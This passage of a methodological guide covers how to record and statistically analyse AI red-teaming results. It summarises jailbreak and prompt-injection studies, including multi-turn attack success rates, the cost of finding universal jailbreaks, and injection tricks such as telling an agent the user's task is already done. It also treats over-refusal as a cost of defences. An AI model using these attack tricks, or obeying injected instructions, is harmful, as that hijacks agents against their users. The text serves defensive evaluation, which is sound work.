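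When a person corrects a score, the old value should stay in the record. Inspect keeps the original along with each correction, its author and the reason. This lets a reviewer check whether the team corrected errors in both directions or only the ones that made its system look bad.

### Describing weaknesses to outsiders

A team can use its own field names as long as the record stays in-house, but a shared format saves work once the team reports a weakness to a supplier or a public database. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has an open data schema for such reports, and garak's *report (AVID)* shows how to convert a scan into that schema.

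DefectDojo instead assigns numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It files prompt injection under CWE-1427 and the exposure of private information under CWE-200. W-019 could fit both, because the attack manipulates the model into leaking an address. DefectDojo chooses by the type of test that found the fault, and calls its mapping a starting point that it will refine. A team that charts weaknesses by category should therefore record which mapping it used, so that a reclassification isn't mistaken for a change in the system.

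International standards may eventually settle some of this. MLCommons took part in an expert contribution on responsible disclosure to one of them, ISO/IEC 42119-8.

### Who may read the records, and for how long

A complete set of attempt records is also a collection of working attacks. If it leaks, attackers can use it, and the attacks will become less useful as tests.

MLCommons publishes each system's overall grade, some results pooled across systems, its scoring rules and its scorer's error rates. It withholds the attack prompts, the code that produces them, and the models and instructions inside the scorer, because a developer who knew those could tune a system to the scorer. It keeps all of this evidence, along with the responses and the human ratings, for authorised auditors and researchers. Maple and colleagues argue that checks on a benchmark should rest on such evidence and on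 independent review rather than on a developer's word. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

They also treated every decision to publish as irreversible, and judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from it. MLCommons won't publish a system's results for a single category of harm until it can give margins of error that cover both scorer mistakes and sampling error.

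A company can apply the same principle on a smaller scale. Developers get the transcripts of known attacks, but only the testers can open the held-out ones. The storage system logs who has opened the held-out transcripts, which helps the company check later whether an attack was still held out on the day of a test. An outside auditor can see everything under a confidentiality agreement.

Testing a hosted model sends every attack to its supplier. MLCommons limited its benchmark to models with downloadable weights partly so that it could control who kept the data. A team that has to use a supplier's service should check how long the supplier stores prompts and whether it trains on them.

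Records should last at least as long as anyone might compare new results with them. Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes, but storage is less of an obstacle than it was, because UK AISI reports that a newer format makes them about ten times smaller for typical agent tests. Compatibility is a bigger worry, because new releases of garak may be unable to read old report files. A team can guard against this by keeping a plain-text copy and noting which version of the tool produced the report. Transcripts from a live product may also contain real customers' details, which the company may have to delete. Using invented customers in the test environment avoids having to delete records for this reason.

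## Choosing the measures to follow

A team with complete records can calculate a dozen measures of the same test, and some may improve while others get worse. It makes sense to choose the measures before seeing the results, because at least one will usually show progress if there are enough to pick from.

### One attempt or many

The one-attempt success rate is the average chance that a single attempt reaches its goal. The success rate within *k* attempts is the share of goals the attacker reaches at least once in *k* attempts. The one-attempt rate suits threats such as a single poisoned email, and the rate within *k* attempts suits an attacker who can keep trying.

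A team can't work out the success rate after many attempts from the one-attempt rate, or the reverse. For example, two systems could both have a one-attempt rate of 1%. On system A, every goal has a 1% chance of success in each attempt. On system B, attacks always succeed on 1% of the goals and never on the rest. After 100 attempts per goal, the attacker would have reached about 63% of the goals on system A but only 1% on system B.

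More generally, if goal *i* has a chance $p_i$ of success in each attempt, the attempts are independent and there are *N* goals, then

$$\text{one attempt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{within } k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

For a given one-attempt rate, the rate within *k* attempts is highest when all goals are equally hard and lowest when each goal is either certain or impossible to achieve. Systems A and B are these two extremes, so a one-attempt rate of 1% can mean anything from 1% to 63% within 100 attempts. The team behind system B can look for what its few broken goals have in common, but system A is slightly weak on every goal, so its team might do better to limit how often a user can try.

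Confusing the two rates can make an attack method look much better than it is, as when one method's 89% success rate within 392 tries was compared with an older method's 31% in one try. The older method searches for a better prompt over 500 steps, but Huang and colleagues, who ran the test, tried only the prompt from the last step. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 prompts and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of them worked.

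They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 forbidden requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues, who wrote these requests, had reported 31% for a single plain attempt on this model and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, with most of the others below 60%. The scorers differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But repeating the plain request *k* times is an easy control, and a team that reports an attack's success within *k* attempts should probably include it.

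A large *k* can hide real progress. If a fix cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 5% for every goal, the success rate within 100 attempts falls only from almost 100% to 99.4%. A larger *k* also increases the effect of scorer mistakes, because one false alarm is enough to mark a goal as reached. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, a system that never fails will appear to fail on 63% of goals within 100 attempts. Having a person confirm at least one success for each goal marked as reached removes most of this error.

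If two tests used different numbers of attempts, the team can still compare them at a smaller *k*. For a goal with *c* successes in *n* recorded attempts, the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 successes in 25 attempts, this gives 36.7% for *k* = 5. The formula works only when the order of attempts doesn't matter, as in replays. For a campaign in which the attacker learns from each failure, the team should instead count only the first *k* attempts at each goal.

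### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

A single-turn attack consists of one prompt and one response. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker continues the conversation and adapts to the replies. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report both kinds of test on 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco, with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. These are some of the success rates:

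| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

The two tests rank the models differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn rate of the 15 and the lowest multi-turn rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look about equally secure on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

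The difference between the columns doesn't reliably measure the effect of letting the attacker persist, because all three Nova models did better in the multi-turn test and the two tests don't seem to have used the same goals. The most common single-turn failures involved hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and extracting the system's prompt. To measure what extra turns add, a team would need to use the same goals in both tests. Cisco's multi-turn rate is also per attack, and a conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher.

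Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on, a setting that has the model work through a problem before answering.

An average over all multi-turn attacks also doesn't show which attack strategies work best. Across the 15 models, success rates for five strategies ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. But within each strategy, success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

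Conley and Chang propose three rules for organisations that release or deploy models:

- Publish the multi-turn success rate for each strategy with every release.
- Consider holding a deployment for review if the success rate rises by more than 3 points on any of the three most successful single-turn techniques or the three weakest types of content.
- Manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models would have needed such a review.

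Publishing results by strategy seems clearly worthwhile. The 3-point limit looks too tight. It comes from the widest margin of error for a whole model, ±2.11 points on 2,006 prompts, but each technique accounts for only some of those prompts. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 30%, the same formula gives about ±9 points, so chance alone would trigger many reviews. The 15-point rule would flag Nova 2 Lite for review even though it had the lowest multi-turn rate, and would pass a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests.

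Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are insecure. The study tested models without the filters that a customer might add, and it recommends Cisco's own classification of attacks. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but the verdicts came from Cisco's own labelling process. Conley and Chang give no error rates for that process, so outsiders can't judge how much labelling mistakes affect the ranking.

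### Time and cost to the first success

Even when an attack succeeds, a team may want to know how much work it took. Suppose five red-teamers each work alone for up to ten hours on goal G-07, obtaining another customer's address. Against the old version of the customer-service assistant, they succeed after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 hours. Five equally skilled people then attack the new version. Two succeed, after 4 and 7 hours, and three run out of time.

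Leaving out the three unbroken runs gives the new version an average of 5.5 hours, which is too low because it excludes the best results. Counting each of them as 10 hours gives 8.2 hours, which is also too low because the system would have held for longer, though nobody knows how much longer. Statisticians call such results censored. The team should record each one as "more than 10 hours". The new version's times are then 4, 7, >10, >10 and >10, so its median is more than 10 hours, against 2 hours for the old version.

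The team can also divide the total hours by the number of successes. Attackers succeeded once every 2.6 hours against the old version (five successes in 13 hours) and once every 20.5 hours against the new one (two successes in 41 hours). This measure uses all the runs, but it assumes that an attacker's chance of success stays the same from hour to hour, which is doubtful if people try their best ideas first. The figure for the new version is also very rough because it is based on only two successes.

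Attack times can be compared between versions only if the attackers are comparable. If the same five people had attacked the old version and then the new one, their experience from the first test would have helped them in the second, and the new version would have looked weaker than it was.

The effort needed for automated attacks can be measured in money instead of hours. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than 75% of forbidden requests in at least one of five domains. The domains are cyberattacks and four kinds of weapons: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive. For the research organisation FAR.AI, they assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from 67 known building blocks and tested them on leading models in June and July 2026.

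One test found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for these models is given as a statistical lower bound, written as "more than" a certain sum. The bound applies only to an attacker who uses the same search. The test left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, partly because they are expensive to run, and someone with a better method might break either model for less.

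The published costs are also for random search. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% at random, and 231 (46%) were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.8%. Timm and colleagues say that other ways of calculating the cost change the dollar figures but not the ranking of the models. Recording the number of queries as well is useful for a team that tracks its own system, because a supplier's price cut would make attacks cheaper without any change in security.

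The Grok results also show why the total number of jailbreaks needs to be broken down by domain. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-designed universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

The scorer's errors may have affected these counts. Checked against human labels, it counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76% overall, just above the threshold for counting as universal, but 67% in biology, which is below it. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since the scorer identified ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than reported, and the cost of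 finding one correspondingly lower.

### Counting weaknesses

A count of open weaknesses shows how many known faults the team still has to fix. The count depends on what the team treats as one weakness, and the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to that.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each trains a model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for the ones that work. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 tasks. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33.39%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's injections, and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The most successful kind hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 47.5% of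 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

He and colleagues suspect that RL-Hammer and PISmith had both found a few tricks and kept reusing them, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete. To check this, they had a language model describe the trick behind each successful attack and sorted the descriptions into basic strategies. They then measured how well these strategies explained unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the first two of nine rounds, although the tool kept finding successful attacks.

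Both tools include a mechanism for keeping attacks varied, but it measures variety only in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attack model made its attacks count as varied by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

The evidence that the larger collection produced a weaker defence is limited. The defence was weaker in three of four comparisons, which covered two models and two training methods. But each test had only 40 tasks, so 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 tasks and 11, and the other three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them. There is better evidence that a tool can add thousands of successes without finding much that is new, which is the finding that matters for counting.

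So a team should group attacks by the trick they use and the part of the system that fails. It can treat two attacks as one weakness if a single repair should stop both. Published lists of techniques can help, but *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, points out that categories overlap in two existing lists. With such a list, one attack could count as two weaknesses unless the team has a rule for choosing between categories. The team should also report the hours spent searching alongside the number of weaknesses found.

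The weakness record supports three other measures. One is time to fix, which runs from the first sighting of a weakness to the first retest that the repair passes. It shows how quickly the developers respond, but is little guide to how hard the system is to attack. Weaknesses that are still open raise the same problem as unbroken runs, because their final times are unknown. Suppose developers fixed three weaknesses in 3, 5 and 8 days, while two others remain open after 40 and 60 days. The median is 5 days for the fixed weaknesses but 8 days for all five. An average over recently fixed weaknesses can also mislead, because it gets worse in the month when the developers repair a year-old weakness.

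The share reopened is the percentage of repairs that later fail a retest. A team that never retests will report 0%, and recent repairs lower the figure because they have had little time to fail. To compare quarters, a team can count only failures within, say, 90 days of each repair, leave out repairs less than 90 days old, and keep the retest schedule the same.

A plain count of weaknesses doesn't reflect their severity. If a company had twenty trivial weaknesses, fixed them all, and introduced one that exposed every customer's address, its count would fall by 95%. The team should therefore report a separate count for each level of severity. It shouldn't add up severity scores instead, because nobody has shown that two "medium" weaknesses are as bad as one "high" one.

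### Attacked rates against a baseline

Some systems give forbidden answers even when nobody disguises the request. MLCommons's Resilience Gap is meant to isolate what the attack adds. Testers send each request in plain form and again as a jailbreak, and compare the results:

$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of responses that don't break the benchmark's rules. Maple and colleagues report that across the eight systems in version 1.0, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. NVR therefore fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

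Three systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The systems may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the scorer may have failed to decode some of the answers. The first would be real resistance, though the systems might then also refuse harmless requests written in the same style.

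The gap between a system's rates of unsafe responses to attacked and plain requests has a serious flaw as a measure of progress, because it can shrink when the system gets worse on plain requests. Suppose a system gives unsafe responses to 2% of plain requests and 20% of attacked ones, and after an update the figures are 8% and 20%. The gap has shrunk by a third, from 18 points to 12, but the system is worse on plain requests and no better under attack.

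The baseline affects the real results just as much. Under attack, the unsafe rates for violent crime and sexual content were almost equal, at 16.67% and 17.67%. Yet the gap was 15.11 points for violent crime and −2.64 for sexual content, because the baselines were 1.56% and 20.31%. The baselines also come from small samples. Each category has 24 requests, sent to eight systems, so 1.56% is three responses out of 192. Ordinary users would not see these rates, because MLCommons selected requests that had already drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models.

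The benchmark's average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this fall as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and scorer all changed. Among the three smaller systems in version 1.0, the gap was still about 21 points.

The scorer's published error rates are hard to reconcile with these results. On responses that people had labelled, the scorer flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At that rate, even perfectly safe systems would have had an unsafe rate of about 38% or higher on the benchmark, but the measured averages were 11.08% and 18.65%. Nobody can therefore use these error rates to correct the benchmark's figures. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than those in the benchmark.

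### Whether the system still does its job

A system can do well on most of these measures by refusing everything. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A team therefore also needs to measure how useful the system is, using the same version and settings that it attacks.

Over-refusal is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. The result depends heavily on which requests the team includes. Hardly any system refuses to give a shop's opening hours, so a test made up of such questions will find little over-refusal. A better test for the customer-service assistant would include legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as a customer asking to see the address on their own account.

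For agents, task success matters as well, because an agent can fail without refusing anything. He et al. measured how many of 97 ordinary tasks Llama-3.1-8B could complete before and after training against prompt injection. Before training, it completed 40.21%. Of the four versions trained on the collections from PISmith and RL-Hammer, the one that best resisted attack completed only 15.46%, and attackers hijacked it in at most 15.0% of tasks. Another version completed 29.90%, and attackers hijacked it in up to 25.0%. A team that looked only at attack success would choose the more resistant version, even though it completed about half as many ordinary tasks as the other.

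A defense can avoid this trade-off. He and colleagues also developed a method called PIPETTE, which rewards the attacker for finding new tricks and trains the agent to ignore injected instructions while finishing the user's task. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections succeeded on at most 10% of tasks against the three models tested this way. According to Zorz, the Qwen3-4B agent trained with PIPETTE completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training.

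He and colleagues also measure "utility under attack", the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still does what the user asked. This can overstate how well an agent copes, because the agent may complete the user's task and also carry out the attacker's instructions. If users get what they asked for in 70 of 100 attacked tasks and attackers succeed in 10, there could be anywhere from 60 to 70 tasks in which the user succeeded and the attacker failed. A team with complete records can count these tasks directly.

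### A set to report together

The right set of measures depends on the system, but it can be short. The table shows an invented report on the customer-service assistant. The multi-turn test has 60 goals with 25 attempts at each, and the searches for weaknesses took 200 hours per version.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt, single-turn | 3% | 1% |
| Success in one attempt, multi-turn | 9% | 4% |
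| Goals reached within 25 multi-turn attempts | 33 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Median time to first success on G-07 | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| Open high-severity weaknesses | 3 | 1 |
| Unsafe responses to plain requests | 2% | 2% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 3% | 11% |
| Customer tasks completed | 88% | 79% |

The unsafe rate on plain requests has its own line so that readers can compare it directly with the rates under attack, instead of relying on the difference between them. Time to fix and the share of issues reopened are left out because they describe the developers' work and fit better in a separate report. Each figure would also need a margin of error.

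In these results, a single attempt is now less likely to succeed, and a skilled person needs longer to obtain a customer's address. But an attacker who can try 25 times still reaches half the goals. The new version also completes fewer tasks and refuses almost four times as many legitimate requests, and those refusals may account for some of the fall in attack success. If the company published only the top two lines, it could truthfully say it had more than halved the attack success rate.

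## Separating a real change from chance

Two runs of the same test on the same system rarely give the same result. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. They succeeded with 56, and with 52 when the researchers repeated the run with identical settings. They reproduced 11 flaws only in the first run and 7 only in the second. An ineffective safeguard installed between the two runs would have seemed to lower the success rate by four percentage points.

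### One comparison in full

Suppose a team attacks two versions of its system on the same 400 goals, with one attempt per goal. The numbers are invented.

| | New version: success | New version: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: success | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Old version: failure | 14 | 338 | 352 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The success rate fell from 12% to 8%. The simplest test treats the two versions' results as unrelated samples of 400. It gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, which is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if both versions were equally vulnerable. This is slightly above 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

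But the samples are related, because both versions faced the same goals. Some goals are hard to reach on any version and others are easy, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the team compares the versions goal by goal. The comparison becomes more precise without extra testing, a gain Miller (2024) calls "free" in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

McNemar's test makes this comparison for results that are either success or failure. It uses only the 44 goals on which the versions differed. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of these goals would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. A split of 30 to 14, or a more lopsided one, has a probability of about 0.02. The same data that just missed significance in the unpaired test now pass it. (A team should settle on the paired test beforehand, rather than try both and report the one it likes.)

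A confidence interval is more useful than the *p*-value, because it gives the range of changes that fit the data. With *b* goals reached only on the old version, *c* only on the new one, and *n* goals in all, an approximate 95% interval for the fall is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}.$$

The improvement is 4 points, give or take 3.2. The new version is probably harder to attack with this suite, but the improvement could be as small as roughly 0.8 points or as large as 7.2.

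A team that reports only the fall from 48 to 32 leaves out the 14 goals that attackers reached on the new version but not on the old one. Some of these may reflect new weaknesses, and one could be worse than all 30 of the goals that attackers no longer reach. Others may reflect old weaknesses that a single attempt missed, just as attacks on seven of the kernel flaws succeeded only in the second run. The team can tell these apart by replaying each of the 14 attacks, perhaps ten times on each version. An attack that works six times in ten on the new version and never on the old one very probably exploits a new weakness. If it works about half the time on both, the weakness was already in the old version. The team should fix the weakness in either case.

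Published reports usually give only the totals, so an outside reader can't run McNemar's test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The standard error of a paired difference (the typical size of its chance error) tends to be about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the invented comparison, they are 1.65 and 1.62 points, respectively. Wang's data all come from tests of whether models answer correctly, so nobody knows how well the rule holds for attacks.

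### Attempts that are not independent

The calculation above assumes that each goal is a separate piece of evidence. If the team had instead written 20 variants of an attack on each of 20 goals, it would still have 400 attempts, but variants aimed at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so the twentieth adds much less evidence than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per goal and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 400 attempts give about as much information as 60 independent ones. If the differences between the two versions were correlated to the same degree, the interval for the four-point fall would run from about −4 to 12 points, and the team could no longer tell whether the system had improved.

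Corrections of this size occur in practice. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On another such test, it was only 10% larger. Because the difference varies this much between tests, a team has to measure it in its own data.

Resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), gives an interval without estimating ρ. For the example here, a program would draw 20 goals at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keep all the variants of each, and recalculate the difference between the versions. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With so few goals, the interval will probably still be a little too narrow.

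The same study compares two samples from one unchanged model to check its whole procedure. A red team can do this with little extra work by testing the old version twice. If its method regularly finds "significant" changes between two such runs, the method underestimates how much results vary by chance.

A report also has to make clear what it is counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 documentation for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval, 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users.

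The kinds of variation a team has to account for also depend on its claim. If it claims only that its recorded attacks no longer work, only variation from one run to the next matters. The choice of goals isn't a source of error, because the claim doesn't cover other attacks. If the team makes a claim about goals it did not test, it also has to allow for the possibility that another 20 goals would have given a different answer.

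### The same prompt ten times

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how much results vary from run to run. They had 20 open models answer each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and a scorer rated every answer from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For most prompts, all ten answers got the same score. For about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.75 apart, and for nearly one in five of all prompts, the lowest score was 0 and the highest was 1.

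Undisguised requests give unstable results too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, 5% to 12% of verdicts changed between seeds, though the scorer caused some of those changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response received the same verdict as the full set of samples 92.5% of the time.

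The overall success rate can be off by less than the 7.5% error rate per request, because lucky successes and lucky failures largely cancel out in an average over 400 goals. One attempt per goal can therefore give a fair estimate of the one-attempt success rate. However, a team can't trust the list of which goals succeeded, which is what developers work from.

Repeating each attempt makes the average more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, a hundred answers per question would lower it only to 6.7 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. So for a fixed number of attempts, trying new goals usually improves the overall estimate more than repeating old ones.

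Miller advises against removing the variation by testing at temperature 0, unless the system will run at that setting. An attack that works 40% of the time for real users might never work at temperature 0, so the test results would not apply to the system people use.

### Comparing campaigns

As Kaur points out, an expert who runs a fresh campaign of a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. To get a second, someone has to start the campaign again from nothing, with a different attacker or random seed.

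*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) shows how far apart such repeats can be. The study ran one automated procedure three times, training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Each run produced 36,864 attacks, and the success rates were 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. Anyone who treated the 110,592 attacks as independent would put the average at 25.3%, give or take 0.3 points. Calculated from the spread of the three runs, the margin is about 20 points either way. (The defending model changed during each run, so a fixed target might have produced less spread.)

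Results also vary in smaller campaigns. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used an automated search to attack GPT-4o-mini. They tried two methods of tracking what the search had already explored, each with the same five random seeds. The first method averaged 4.6 findings per run and the second 1.8, but a single seed produced 16 of the first method's 23 findings, and its other four runs averaged 1.75. Most findings in these experiments were also false alarms. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that comparisons based on one seed are unreliable.

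Many published comparisons still rest on one campaign per system. In *ACEA* (2026), a testing arena for attack and defence tools, an attacker learns over thirty rounds against each defence. The arena clears the attacker's memory before each new pairing, so lessons from one defence don't help against the next. Most of the results come from a single run, and because the attacker learns from round to round, the success rate over those thirty rounds is one observation.

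A permutation test is a simple way to compare a few campaigns. Suppose a team runs three campaigns against each of the old and new versions and counts the goals reached in each campaign. If the versions were equally vulnerable, any three of the six results could equally well have come from the old version, and there are 20 ways to choose those three. Even if every campaign on the old version reached more goals than every campaign on the new one, a two-sided test would also count the opposite arrangement, so the *p*-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10.

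With four campaigns per version, there are 70 arrangements, and the smallest possible *p* is 2/70, or 0.029. With only one per version, as in the earlier example where the red team reached 24 goals and then 21, *p* is always 1. If the same red-teamers attack both versions and the team compares each person's two results, *p* can fall below 0.05 only with at least six people.

Most teams don't have the resources to run eight two-week campaigns for every release. They can instead run several short automated campaigns with different seeds, and use human campaigns mainly to find weaknesses. Past campaigns against an unchanged version also show how much results vary by chance.

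If the campaigns share a set of test items, the analysis should allow for chance in both the attackers' runs and the selection of items. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) does this by simulating 10,000 reruns of the study. Each rerun redraws the attackers' runs and the test items, and uses the same items for every condition so that their difficulty mostly cancels out. The three attacking models stay fixed, so the resulting interval doesn't cover what a different attacker might achieve.

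### How many goals a test needs

A test that is too small will miss real changes. The probability that a test detects a change of a given size is its power, and 80% is a common target. For two unrelated samples and the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent goals needed per version is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates on the two versions. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, a team needs roughly 1,060 goals per version. That is the size of rise at which Cisco's proposed release rule would have a team consider holding a deployment, and few red teams have that many independent goals in one category.

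Pairing also reduces the number of goals needed here. If the results on the two versions had a correlation of about 0.4, as in the invented comparison, about 640 shared goals would be enough.

Changes take far more prompts to detect when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per version, even with a test designed to detect only a fall. A test using AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, would detect that fall 23% of the time.

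The invented comparison was itself fairly small. If the true fall were exactly four points, a repeat of the whole test would reach significance only about two times in three, so a nonsignificant repeat would not refute the original result.

A non-significant result does not show that nothing has changed. A team that wants to claim a new system prompt did not make its system easier to attack should decide beforehand how large a rise in the attack success rate it could tolerate (for instance, two percentage points). It can make the claim if the whole confidence interval for the change lies below that limit. A small test will usually be inconclusive, and the team should then say so.

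These formulas also leave out error from the scorer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between scoring models adds error that adding test items does not reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored choices such as the scoring model were 53% to 70% too small in applications that included safety.

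### Many categories, many looks

Suppose nothing has changed between two versions, but the team tests for a change in each of 20 categories of harm at the 5% threshold. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team could announce progress on fraud, or raise an alarm about self-harm, when neither has changed.

Holm's correction deals with this by setting stricter thresholds. The team sorts its 20 *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false claim at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. It seems better suited to deciding which categories deserve a closer look, while Holm's correction seems better suited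 to claims a company will publish.

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) used McNemar's test on 164 programming problems to measure how much a malicious agent harmed a team of cooperating agents. For one small model, the sabotaged team solved more problems than the honest one, with an uncorrected *p* of 0.021. That would count as significant if it were the only test, but the study ran ten such tests for each style of prompting. Under Holm's correction, a value of 0.021 then passes only if at least eight of the other nine are smaller. The invented comparison has almost the same *p*, so it would have to meet the same condition if it were one of ten categories.

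The correction for multiple comparisons only works if it covers every comparison the team made. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore applies it to all pairs of models by default, not just the ones a user might prefer to report. A simpler approach is to name one main comparison before the test and use the breakdown by category to find differences worth testing later.

Small categories often have too few runs to reliably detect anything but a large change. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, calculates that the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 43 points with 20 runs per condition and about 19 points with 100. It treats results based on 20 runs as purely descriptive.

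Repeated comparisons over time raise the risk of a false alarm. If a team compares each of twelve monthly releases with the one before, at the 5% threshold, it has almost an even chance of at least one false alarm in a year without real changes. Checking a single test while it is still running also raises the risk. If a team checks at five evenly spaced points in its planned attempts, and stops as soon as *p* drops below 0.05, it will wrongly find a change about 14% of the time. Requiring *p* to be below about 0.016 at each of the five checks brings the overall risk back to 5%.

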